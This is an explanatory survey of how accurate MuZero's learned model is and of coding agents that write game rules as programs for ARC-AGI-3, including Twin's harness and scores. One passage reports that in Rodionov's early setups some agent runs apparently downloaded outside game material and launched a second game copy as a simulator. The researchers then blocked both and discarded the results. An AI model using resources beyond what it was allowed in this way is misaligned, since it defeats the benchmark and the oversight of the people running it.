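MuZero uses search to compute the policy targets that the network learns to imitate, to choose moves while it collects training data, and to choose moves in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on separately. The table shows scores on a scale from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for full MuZero.

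| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead to compute targets) | 46.7% |
| Policy targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing moves in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. An agent that trained with search and then played directly from its policy network, without searching, kept about 90% of the full score. Search during the final test made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, the task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum.

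When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps during training, the agents still learned to play reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. A model that is accurate for only two steps could therefore support much of MuZero's learning, and high scores on these tasks are weak evidence that the model is accurate ten or twenty steps ahead.

### Measuring the model's errors

Jinke He and colleagues measured the model's errors directly. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently, and 20 on Breakout. They then took a real state, fixed a sequence of $h$ actions, and compared the rewards that these actions would really earn with the rewards that the model predicted:

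$$\text{error} = \left|\ \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\ \right|$$

Here $r$ is the real reward and $\hat r$ the predicted one. In Cart Pole the agent earns 1 point for every step that the pole stays up. If the pole falls after six steps of a ten-step plan but the model predicts that it will stay up for all ten, the error is 4, ignoring the discount.

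The model should do best on the agent's own policy, which produced the training data. On that policy, its error was close to zero one or two steps ahead but grew steadily with the horizon. He and colleagues tested horizons no longer than the one used in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. Even within that range and on the agent's own policy, MuZero's model was not value equivalent.

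The model predicted rewards less accurately for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. He and colleagues found this by listing every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, then ranking them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The pattern seemed to get stronger during training, perhaps because a trained agent settles on fewer actions and stops collecting data about the rest.

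If a model doesn't predict that a better policy would earn more, searching it for longer won't find that policy. To test for this problem, He and colleagues used models from early in training to evaluate the policies that the same agents followed later. The early models were badly wrong about these policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was less clear in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for a good policy to earn visibly more than a mediocre one.

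### How the policy prior hides the errors

The same researchers then tested how well the agents could plan with these models. MuZero normally scores the end of each simulated line with its value network, which can compensate for a bad model. They replaced this estimate with random play inside the model, so the result depended on the model's predictions. They also ran each search twice, once with the agent's policy prior and once with a uniform prior that gives every action the same probability.

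With the uniform prior, planning in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than planning with the true rules. With the policy prior, planning did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was much smaller than a perfect model would have allowed. In Breakout, planning never did better than the prior alone.

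In AlphaZero, the policy prior saves time by directing the search to good moves. When the search uses exact rules, more simulations can make up for a poor prior. He et al. found that, except in Breakout, removing the prior hurt performance more with MuZero's learned model than with the true one, and extra simulations did not quickly close the gap. They suspected that the prior also keeps the search to actions whose results the model can predict. They tested this in Cart Pole and found smaller value errors along the lines explored under the policy prior than along those explored under the uniform prior.

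The prior also protects the search from errors in the value network. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the prior. Scores collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator and only the value network could be wrong. In Sokoban each position has five possible actions, so a five-step breadth-first search tries each action once and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This did much worse than following the policy network without any search. The agent rarely takes most of those actions, so its value estimates for them are unreliable, and the search picks the action whose value is most overestimated.

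This protection has a drawback when an opponent makes an unfamiliar move. Unverzagt (2023), in *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*, trained a MuZero-style agent on noughts and crosses by self-play. Good players of this game always draw, so a well-trained agent sees few positions that follow a blunder. Unverzagt then tested the agent on every decision that can arise in the game, and it made about 340 bad ones, averaged over ten training runs. In one position after an opponent's blunder, the model rated a losing reply as good.

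The remedy was to start each training game with deliberate mistakes, by drawing moves from a flattened, more random version of the agent's policy. At a random point, the agent returned to normal play. It learned values from the real result only for the part of the game after this switch, so the deliberate mistakes did not distort its estimates. The average number of bad decisions fell from 340 to 0.8. Counting every bad decision is possible only in a tiny game, but larger systems have the same weakness. Unverzagt's motivating example is KataGo, a top Go program that searches with the exact rules. Other researchers had beaten it with a strategy simple enough for an amateur, by steering it into positions that its self-play never reached.

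### What the hidden states contain

Predicted rewards show only part of what a model has learned. Guei and colleagues examined the rest using a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. They trained the decoder for 9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and compared its pictures with what happened in the actual game after the same moves.

In the two board games, the decoded stones were sharp for the first few steps but had blurred by step 20. The decoded boards still roughly matched the real ones even when the model ran from the opening position to the end of a game. In the Atari games, the decoded pictures matched the real ones for about five steps, the number MuZero is trained to predict ahead, and then became less accurate. The errors were worst for small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts. Guei and colleagues attribute the difference between the board games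 and Atari to Atari's visual complexity. In all five games, the errors were generally larger for positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer reached. This agrees with He and colleagues' findings about unfamiliar behaviour.

The hidden state can contain information that is blurry or missing in the decoder's picture. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even before the model had predicted any steps, yet the agent averaged about 359 points, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out presumably added little to the decoder's training error. Training the decoder also changes the hidden state, because it pushes MuZero to keep visual details that ordinary training doesn't require.

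*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) compared hidden states without decoding them. The experiments used MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. MuZero can compute a hidden state for step 20, for example, either by encoding the real observation at that step or by encoding the first observation and applying the dynamics function twenty times. Ideally, both would give the same hidden state. In these agents, the two sequences of hidden states repeatedly diverged into different regions of the hidden space across experiments.

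The separation does not by itself make the predictions wrong, because the prediction function can learn the correct value in both regions, but learning the same thing twice wastes data. De Vries and colleagues also tested the agents "blindfolded", showing them the real state only at intervals and relying on the model in between. All the agents still reached the top of the hill when they saw the real state once every ten steps. One version with an extra training term reached it with gaps of up to 200 steps, though this was a single run. A model can therefore be good enough to act on for some time even if its hidden states look wrong, at least in a simple task where the agent follows its usual policy.

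### Why MuZero plays well with a flawed model

MuZero can play at a superhuman level with an unreliable model partly because not all of the model's errors affect its choice of move. A strong player rarely needs to know exactly what would happen after a terrible move. It only has to rate that move below the good ones, and the policy prior already does most of this. The studies offer two further explanations, which apply to different games.

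Guei and colleagues argue that averaging removes many of the errors. Suppose the true value of a line in Go is 0.5 and the model's estimates along it are 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.35. Each is off by at least 0.1, but their average is 0.51. The tree search uses averages like this one. In Go, an average over 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than the estimates one step ahead. In Pong, averaging made no difference, because the errors tended to go in the same direction. If the four estimates had been 0.7, 0.65, 0.7 and 0.6, their average would still have been too high by 0.16.

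Guei and colleagues also show that a tree search still finds the best move in the long run if the average error for each action shrinks to zero. This condition is the weak point of the argument, because it looked plausible for Go but failed in Pong. The search also returns most often to the branches that look best, so it doesn't sample its estimates at random, and some of those branches look good only because the model overestimates their value.

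In their test of larger trees, agents for Go and Gomoku kept improving as the number of simulations grew. The Pong agent scored equally well however many simulations it used, because the game is easy enough to play almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance dropped once the search reached thousands of simulations. These agents were much smaller than DeepMind's and were trained with 16 or 18 simulations per move, but they show the same contrast between Go and Atari that Schrittwieser and colleagues reported.

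He et al. suggest that the model may help mainly by improving the network. To predict rewards and values several steps ahead, the network has to represent features of the game that matter later, and these features also improve its policy and value estimates for the current state. On this view, MuZero would benefit from learning a model even if it never searched.

*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) comes close to testing this. Its agent trains a model like MuZero's as an extra task and uses it to look one step ahead when updating the policy, but chooses its moves directly from the policy network. On the 57 Atari games it matched MuZero's median score, although the researchers ran the largest version only twice. In an earlier experiment on Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training with a standard model-free method. The final score was far lower, and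 they suspected that the missing search was responsible. Muesli's result shows that an agent can reach MuZero's level on Atari without deep search, provided that it still learns a model.

The same explanation doesn't work for full-size Go. Longer searches make a trained MuZero much stronger there, so its model does support planning. The model probably works better in Go because a position changes by fixed rules, one stone at a time, and because self-play against an equally strong opponent covers the moves that matter.

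### Nobody has counted the illegal moves

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) confirms that every node below the root of MuZero's search tree has a branch for every action in the game, including illegal ones. Only a low prior keeps the search away from the illegal actions. In full-size Go, each new node has 362 branches, one for each of the 361 points and one for a pass. After 100 moves without captures, 100 of those branches would place a stone on an occupied point.

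No published study appears to have measured how often the search follows such branches. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave no figure, and Guei and colleagues counted the positions past the end of the game but not the illegal moves before it.

The agent in *Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* would have been well suited to such a count, since it predicts the legal moves explicitly. For each action it outputs a number $M$ between 0 (illegal) and 1 (legal) and adjusts the action's value $Q$ to

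$$Q_M = M\,Q + (1-M)\,c$$

where $c$ is a penalty, set to −1 for noughts and crosses. If the model gives an occupied square a value of 0.8 and correctly sets $M$ to 0.1, the adjusted value is −0.82 and the search avoids the square. If it wrongly sets $M$ to 0.9, the adjusted value is 0.62, which may beat every legal move. The paper acknowledges that the predicted masks are imperfect but doesn't report how often they are wrong. Its best agents averaged 0.48 against a scripted opponent, where the researchers expected a very good player to score about 0.5, so the mistakes can't have been very costly.

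In any game with known rules, a researcher could easily replay each branch of MuZero's search tree in the real game and record what share of simulations pass through an illegal move, and at what depth. The evidence so far is indirect. MuZero's strength in Go kept growing in searches a hundred times longer than those it trained with, which would be surprising if illegal moves were badly distorting the search. This problem can't occur in Atari, where every action is always legal.

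### Attempts to repair the model

The most common fix is a training term like EfficientZero's, which ties the predicted hidden states to real observations. De Vries and colleagues tested this term and an alternative that trains a decoder to reconstruct the observation. Both made MuZero learn faster in MountainCar, where the only reward comes at the top of the hill, and the first helped more. Neither helped reliably in Cart Pole, which gives a reward at every step. Plain MuZero succeeded in about three quarters of the Cart Pole runs, whereas AlphaZero, which uses the exact rules, always succeeded. De Vries and colleagues suspect that the extra terms help most when rewards are rare, because observations then provide information missing from the rewards.

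EfficientZero learns from little data, and the 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning* reports that all three of its changes to MuZero helped, the hidden-state term most. The term's benefit is harder to see when data is plentiful. In the 2025 version of their paper, Guei and colleagues varied the weight of the decoder and switched the hidden-state term on and off, in Go and Breakout. The term made the decoded Breakout screens much clearer, but neither change had a consistent effect on playing strength. Hamrick and colleagues had also found that training MuZero to reconstruct observations made its model slightly more accurate but did not change how MuZero behaved.

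These terms also do little about moves that the agent never tries. Unverzagt's agents already had EfficientZero's term when they made their 340 bad decisions, and different data fixed the problem. The correction that Voelcker and colleagues proposed in 2025 addresses another fault, the bias that arises in random environments, and can't supply the missing experience either.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists model error as a standard failure mode of MuZero-style agents. When a model predicts rewards well but planning fails, the book recommends measuring the accuracy of the predicted values separately at each depth, much as He and colleagues did.

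### What these games leave untested

In most of these experiments the agent trained and played in the same environment. Hamrick and colleagues also trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them in mazes they had never seen. Planning with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores dropped sharply with larger searches. Planning with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new mazes, then fell with even larger searches.

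The simulator result is more worrying for anyone who hopes that learning the rules will be enough. These agents had a perfect simulator of the new mazes and still played them poorly, because the policy and value networks that guided the search had been trained on the old mazes.

He et al. chose deterministic, fully visible games, the setting for which MuZero was designed. In such games, any difference between the predicted and actual outcomes is due to an error in the model. In a random environment, a single outcome can differ from a correct prediction, so the same measurement requires many repetitions from the same state. A simulator can provide these, but a warehouse or a website usually can't.

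Their measure also depends on frequent rewards. If only one plan in 10,000 reaches the goal and no other plan earns anything, a model that always predicts a reward of zero is exactly right about 9,999 plans. Its average error is very low, but it is useless for finding the goal. A low prediction error is therefore reassuring only if the agent has already found the reward. MuZero's score of 0 in Montezuma's Revenge shows how an agent can get stuck when rewards are rare.

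## Agents that write the rules of an unknown game as a program

MuZero trained on up to 20 billion frames of each Atari game, and its knowledge of the rules is stored in network weights, where nobody can read a rule or correct it by hand. An agent built on a large language model can instead write the rules as a computer program. The agent makes a few moves, writes a program that predicts what each action does, and tests it on every step recorded so far. If a prediction is wrong, the agent edits the code. Once the program reproduces the whole record, the agent can use it to search for a plan, as AlphaZero did with a simulator that people had written.

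Researchers call such a program an executable world model. It includes at least a transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and a goal predicate, which checks whether the goal has been reached. Fixing an error in the program may take one line of code. The language model's training data also includes text about games in general, so a few dozen recorded steps can be enough for it to write a usable rule.

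### From game records to programs

The task is older than language models that can write code. In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game, written in logic, and must play it. Cropper, Evans and Law reversed this in *Inductive General Game Playing* (2019), where a learner receives records of play and must recover the rules. It must learn which moves are *legal*, what is true *next* after a move, what each player scores (the *goal* rules), and which positions are *terminal*. In noughts and crosses, the learner would have to find that a player may mark only an empty square and that three marks in a row win. These rules cover everything that AlphaZero took from its simulator.

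*WorldCoder* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) gave the job of writing the rules to a language model. The model writes a transition function $\hat T$ and a reward function $\hat R$ in Python, under two constraints. The first is consistency with the record:

$$\hat T(s,a) = s' \quad\text{and}\quad \hat R(s,a,s') = r \quad\text{for every recorded step } (s,a,r,s')$$

The second is optimism, which requires that some sequence of actions leads to a reward inside the program. Suppose an agent is in a room with a key and a locked door and has never received a reward. A program that never gives a reward fits this record, but a planner can't use it. Optimism rules that program out, so the language model has to write one in which, say, opening the door gives a reward. The agent then tries to open the door and gets either a reward or a counterexample to the program. Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026)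 point out in *Twin* that this is the principle behind R-max, applied to whole programs.

WorldCoder needs someone to describe each scene as a list of objects. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) reran it on six small grid worlds with keys and doors, where such descriptions exist. It mastered four, but on a fifth its planner found no route to the reward within 24 hours of computing. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij and colleagues, 2025) scaled up the approach by combining many small programs into one model.

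*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the written rules of a game and some recorded games, and has it write functions that return the next state, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. Monte Carlo tree search then plans with these functions. Recorded games can show that the list of legal moves is missing a move, since every move that somebody played must be on it. They can show that the list includes illegal moves only if they also record which moves the game offered in each position. Without that record, the method relies on the written rules to exclude illegal moves, whereas safe action-model learning forbids any action that nobody has tried.

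### How Twin builds its model of a game

Twin, which appeared in August 2026, receives neither written rules nor a list of objects. It plays the games of ARC-AGI-3, which have several levels and show a board of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The only sign of success it receives is the end of a level. The score runs from 0 to 100 and compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time, so extra actions can lower the score but extra thinking does not. Twin consists of a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and a harness that controls when the agent may act.

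The agent in Twin keeps a Python file with two functions. `step` takes a board and an action and returns the next board, and `goal_reached` takes a board and returns true or false. At the start, `step` returns the board unchanged and `goal_reached` always returns false. The agent needs no function for legality because the game lists the four to six available actions, one of which may be a click on any cell. A click on the empty background is legal but does nothing, and `step` has to predict that.

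The agent has to find out the rules of the game ft09. The board shows cards with coloured tiles around a small pattern. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and a level ends when every tile has the colour that the pattern next to it specifies.

Before each action, a routine called *Validate* replays the whole record through `step`. The harness blocks the action until every predicted board matches the recorded one in all 4,096 cells. When the agent made its first click in ft09, its program already contained the rule that a click switches a tile between two colours. The agent must have guessed this from the picture. The program predicted the tile correctly but got two cells wrong in the bottom row, where a bar gets shorter with each click that has an effect. The agent added a rule for the bar, and validation passed again.

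When validation fails, a second routine, *Explore*, groups the cells the program got wrong by the action taken and by their colours before and after it. The agent receives the group that fails most often as a bug report. After the repair, the program must reproduce the entire record again, so a fix that breaks an older rule is detected.

When validation passes, *Plan* searches the program for a route to the goal, trying all sequences of one action, then of two, and so on. Writing $\hat R$ for `goal_reached` and $\hat T$ for `step`, it looks for actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$ with

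$$\hat s_0 = s, \qquad \hat s_i = \hat T(\hat s_{i-1}, a_i), \qquad \hat R(\hat s_k) = 1, \qquad k \le 8$$

and gives up after 20,000 boards. The first route it finds is also the shortest within these limits. In click games it considers only a shortlist of cells, because 4,096 possible clicks per move would swamp the search.

The harness then carries out the plan one action at a time, compares each new board with the prediction, and stops at the first difference. The mismatch goes into the record as a counterexample, and the agent must repair its program before continuing. Stopping early limits the compounding errors that make long plans in a learned model unreliable, because a wrong rule wastes one action instead of the rest of the plan. Of the actions the agent chose, 92.9% followed a plan it had already tried in the program, and the rest were deliberate probes. The result differed from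 the prediction on about a fifth of all actions.

### Guessing the goal before the first win

An agent can learn how the game behaves from every action, but it gets an example of success only when it completes a level. Over all 25 public games, Twin collected 11,557 examples of game behavior and 179 of success. It starts each game with no examples of success, so its planner has no target.

When Twin has no goal to plan towards, it guesses one. The harness uses the program to search up to 14 moves ahead and looks for boards with visible signs of progress. These signs are a colour disappearing, a new colour appearing, a small region changing while the rest stays still, or much of the board changing at once. If it finds none, it takes the board that differs most from the current one. The coding agent then writes a goal predicate that describes what distinguishes the best candidate.

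This predicate has to reject every board in the record, because the record never contains a winning board. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the winning board when it signals that a level is complete. In the runs they report, Skoutnev and colleagues instructed the agent in the prompt to check the predicate against the record, and the harness they released enforces this check.

The agent plans the cheapest route to the candidate and follows it, which can end in three ways:

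- The level ends. The guess is right, and the agent rewrites `goal_reached` to accept the board that its program had predicted for that moment.
- The agent reaches exactly the board it was aiming for and the level goes on. The guess is wrong, and the harness never proposes that board again.
- A prediction fails on the way. The agent has learned something about the rules but nothing about the goal, so it repairs `step`, keeps the guess and plans a new route.

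If the search finds no candidate at all, the agent tries one control or click that it hasn't used yet.

In ft09, the first candidate goal was a card whose tiles matched its pattern, and the fourth action of the game ended the level. `goal_reached` then wrongly classified the untouched board of the second level as solved, because the predicate described one finished board rather than the general rule. Sutton's maze with an unmarked goal has the same ambiguity. The agent rewrote the predicate as a condition on every card. Later levels added more colours and tiles that also switch their neighbours. The final program has 305 lines, including a function that calculates the necessary clicks directly. The agent finished the six levels in 80 actions, compared with 208 for people.

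### How accurate the programs were

Twin cleared 179 of the 183 levels and 23 of the 25 games, for a score of 93.3. The first goal it committed to was right on 156 of the 179 levels, or 87%, and search found the goal on the others.

To measure the accuracy of the transition rules, Skoutnev and colleagues had the harness store each prediction before the action, so that the agent couldn't change it afterwards. The program exactly predicted the results of 79.0% of the 10,392 combinations of board and action that were new to the agent. A later test paired boards the agent had visited with actions it had never taken there. The final programs predicted 70.1% of these 20,790 cases, a lower share even though they included every repair. In MuZero, He and colleagues found a similar pattern, since its model was worse for actions that the agent was unlikely to choose.

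The most extreme case was the game wa30, where the final program reproduced 712 of 713 recorded steps but only 9.9% of the untried ones. Twin still cleared all of the game's nine levels with 39% as many actions as humans, so a program can be wrong about many things its agent doesn't need. The test is also strict, because a prediction fails if even one cell of the board is wrong. In the game cd82, 43% of the predictions failed, mostly because they got a progress bar along the bottom edge wrong.

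Exact replay can't close this gap because several rules can fit the same record, as with the lit button earlier. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which every wall so far has stood in column 7, so the record fits both "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7". Preferring simple code favours the first rule but doesn't prove it.

Skoutnev and colleagues also tested whether the final programs support planning. They restored the board to six moves before each win and ran the same search in both the program and the real game. On the 174 levels where this was possible, the search found a way to finish 159 in the real game but only 107 in the program. Of those 107 plans, 82 worked in the real game, and 80 of the 82 were as short as possible.

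The goal predicates were looser than the 87% figure implies, because it counts only one guess per level. When Skoutnev and colleagues applied `goal_reached` to the predicted result of every action, it returned true 646 times, but only 138 of those actions ended a level. It also missed 41 wins. False wins matter because the planner stops at the first board the predicate accepts. In games where more of the predicted wins were false, more of the plans in the six-move test failed.

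### How much of the score comes from the program

Skoutnev and colleagues switched off the whole harness and let plain Codex play the same games with the same model. It cleared 148 levels and scored 61.1, which is the fair comparison for Twin's 93.3. They also quote a score of 7.8 for the model playing directly, which OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. That score is from a different set of games, so the difference between 7.8 and 93.3 doesn't measure what the harness adds.

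Twin processed 2.4 times as many tokens as plain Codex to gain its 32 points, though it took about half as many actions. Twin's limit was twice the human number of actions per game, and ten of the twelve games that plain Codex left unfinished stopped just past that number.

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) separated the effects of the parts by running four agents on the same games, since switching everything off at once doesn't show which part mattered. The first agent had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program. The third received regular prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth also received tools for checking it against the record and a fixed layout for the code. All four could run short scripts at any time. The table gives their mean scores.

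| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The agent that wrote a program without checking it did worse than the agent that used plain text in three of the four rows. The agent with the checking tools came first in all four, sometimes narrowly. Each agent played each game only once per row, so the small differences may be due to chance. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made a bigger difference than most of the design choices.

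Rodionov then ran two of the agents with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Twin. At maximum effort, the agent that kept only text cleared every public level with 41% fewer actions than people. The agent with the checked program also cleared every level, scored higher, and could do it at a lower effort setting. So with GPT-5.6 Sol, an agent no longer needs an executable world model to finish the public games, although having one still saves actions. The gap between Twin and plain Codex therefore can't be due to the program alone. Rodionov's text-only agent differed from plain Codex in other ways, such as the prompts it received between levels and after each failure.

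Written notes seem to help even an agent that writes the rules as a program. Zhao and colleagues' agent keeps a rulebook in ordinary language and translates it into code. Without the rulebook, it still cleared the three games they tried, but needed 677 actions instead of 617. Notes can record that two rules are still possible, even though the program has to implement one of them to run.

### The two games Twin did not finish

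In sp80, Twin cleared five levels and then spent 928 of its 1,037 actions on the sixth. Its transition rules were good, with 92.3% of its predictions exact during play, but it never found the goal of that level. This may have been related to an error on the earlier levels, where `goal_reached` indicated a win one button press too early five times. In those cases, the agent had identified the right arrangement but not the press that completes the level.

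The other game, sc25, has a hidden countdown on its fourth level. Twin had to work out the right order of actions, but because no board shows the countdown, its program couldn't test an order without playing it in the real game. Twin used 647 of its 701 actions on that level and finished with a score of 32.7. Plain Codex cleared five levels by trial and error and scored 44.8. OPINE-World cleared all six levels and needed 32 actions for the fourth. Part of the difference may be that OPINE-World's programs can carry information over from earlier boards, while Twin's `step` receives only a single board.

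### When other agents settle on a goal

OPINE-World makes notes about possible goals from the beginning, but its planner doesn't pursue a reward until the agent has completed a level. Until then the agent experiments. To choose its experiments, it groups what it has seen by type of object, action and surroundings. Suppose a piece has tried to move right ten times and moved on six of them. In a game without chance, mixed results mean that the description leaves something out. Courtis and colleagues score the uncertainty of a group as

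$$1 - \frac{\text{count of the most common result}}{1 + \text{number of tries}}$$

which is $1 - 6/11$, or 0.45, for these ten tries. If the agent separates the tries with a wall on the right from those without, it gets four failures out of four and six successes out of six. The scores fall to 0.20 and 0.14, and the agent can turn to something it understands less. In effect, it has discovered a precondition for moving right.

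OPINE-World, using Claude Opus 4.8 as its language model, scored 78.4 with this bookkeeping and 58.2 without it. In nine games where the two versions cleared different numbers of levels, the full version observed 920 different effects and the reduced one 449. The reduced version observed too little, although it could describe nearly everything it did observe.

If guessing the goal early saves actions, the saving should appear on the first level of each game. Twin used 444 actions in total on the first levels of the 25 games in the records that Skoutnev and colleagues published, and OPINE-World used 744. This fits the idea but doesn't prove it, because the two agents used different language models.

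Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which later papers call EWM or baseline1, established the loop that Twin builds on. The agent writes a program, checks it against the record, plans in it and stops at the first wrong prediction. The loop has no separate stage for the goal. Instead, Rodionov prompts the agent to write a goal check along with the rest of the code and lets it decide when. The agent is also prompted to run the checks, but it can act without running them. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 games and scored 58.1.

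Rodionov found that some agents had looked for an easier way to learn the rules. In early versions of the set-up, one run appears to have downloaded outside material about its game, and another seems to have started a second copy of the game, which would have served as a simulator. Rodionov blocked both methods and discarded the results.

The results also varied a lot. On ft09, GPT-5.4 scored 100, while the stronger GPT-5.5 scored only 57.8. Rodionov suspects that an agent sometimes commits to a wrong program early and then keeps refining it without considering alternatives.

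Skoutnev and colleagues consider Schema (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) the closest design to Twin and say that it works out the goal as well as the transition rules. Schema scored 98.98 on the public games by switching to a second language model where the first did badly.

Memento 3, the rulebook agent, treats the goal like any other rule. Its rulebook can contain a guess about the goal before the first win, and the agent revises the guess when a level ends or fails to end. A new version of the program must reproduce the record exactly, and the language model must also judge that the code matches the rulebook. With Claude Opus 5, the agent cleared all 25 games using 44% as many actions as humans took.

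To try to prevent early commitment, Zhao and colleagues also had the agent maintain two rulebooks with two programs, pick one of them for each plan, and check both against every result. On wa30 this reduced the number of actions from 899 to 597, with one run of each version. They warn that clearing the public games no longer shows what a world model contributes, because strong language models can now clear them with several different designs.

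### What these agents take for granted

All of these agents rely on the game being deterministic. `step` returns one board, so if the same action on the same board led to two results, no version of `step` could reproduce the record. Twin would then never be allowed to move again, and OPINE-World would look for a distinction that doesn't exist. In a game with dice, an agent would have to predict probabilities, and a single wrong prediction would no longer prove that its program needs repair.

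The state must also be visible or recoverable. Twin handled one kind of hidden information in the game bp35, where the screen shows less than half of the map and scrolls with the player. It used an action to look at each new strip, stored the strip in its program, and cleared all nine levels in fewer actions than people did. This worked because the hidden part of the map, unlike a hidden countdown, doesn't change while it is off screen.

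Exact comparison suits small boards with a few colours. Two photographs of the same kitchen never match in every pixel, so for a robot's program someone would have to choose a threshold for what counts as a correct prediction. Zhao and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in Atari Pong. Their program never reproduced the screen perfectly, so they also judged it by how well the agent played with it. The agent won all three test games 21–0 after learning from 9,504 frames, while EfficientZero used 400,000 frames to reach an average margin of 20.1 points. But EfficientZero started from random weights, whereas the language model could draw on its earlier training.

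These agents are given the full list of actions, so they only have to find out what each action does. A failed prediction leads at worst to a lower score or a restarted level.

The most important assumption is that the game signals the end of a level. Twin needs this signal to tell whether its guess about the goal is right. Without it, the agent, like the robot asked to tidy a room, could still learn every transition rule and plan a route to any arrangement, but it could not check its guess about the goal.

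## The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark: results on games that hide their rules and goals

The program-writing agents played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which the agents' designers could study beforehand. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, withholds another 110 games and uses half of them to test language models. On those 55 games, the best model scored 0.50% in March 2026, and by November one had scored 100%. The tests did not require models to write the rules as a program or check them against a record, so it is unclear whether designers need to build a world model into an agent.

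### How the games work

Each ARC-AGI-3 game uses some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on any cell of the board. The board changes only when the player acts, so taking longer to think carries no penalty. To keep general knowledge from helping, *ARC-AGI-3* excludes letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Players can still rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

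The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. After the tutorial, an agent usually has some idea of the goal. It is unlikely to win later levels by luck, because the designers accept such a level only if random play solves it at most once in 10,000 attempts. They are more lenient with tutorials, and random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

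When the designers map a game's possible states, they record an invalid action as a step that changes nothing. The benchmark therefore treats illegal and ineffective actions alike, and both count as moves. Learning to avoid such actions was enough to win a preview competition in 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The preview ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, which allowed extensive trial and error.

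### How the score works

The full benchmark makes trial and error expensive. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent needs $a$, the level scores

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If people need 40 actions to complete a level and the agent needs 50, the agent's score for that level is $(40/50)^2 = 0.64$. If it needs 80 actions, the score falls to 0.25. Official tests stop an agent at five times the human number of actions, where completing the level would score 0.04.

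Later levels count more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/21$, or about 29%. If it needed 50 actions for every 40 of the humans', it would score 18%. An agent that beats the baseline on one level can make up for a slower one, but its total for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. (The text of the paper caps a level at 115%, whereas the formula, which squares the capped ratio, allows 132%.)

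The baseline comes from ten members of the public, who each tried the game once without instructions. For each level, the Foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score of 100% therefore means that the agent used about as few actions as a typical person who succeeded. This is better than a typical tester would do, because the baseline excludes people who gave up on a level. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

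The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten testers for each game completed every level. The median attempt, successful or not, lasted 7.4 minutes.

### Three sets of games

Besides the 25 public games, there are 55 *semi-private* games, on which the Foundation tests companies' models over the internet, and 55 *fully private* ones for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics. With the Foundation's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

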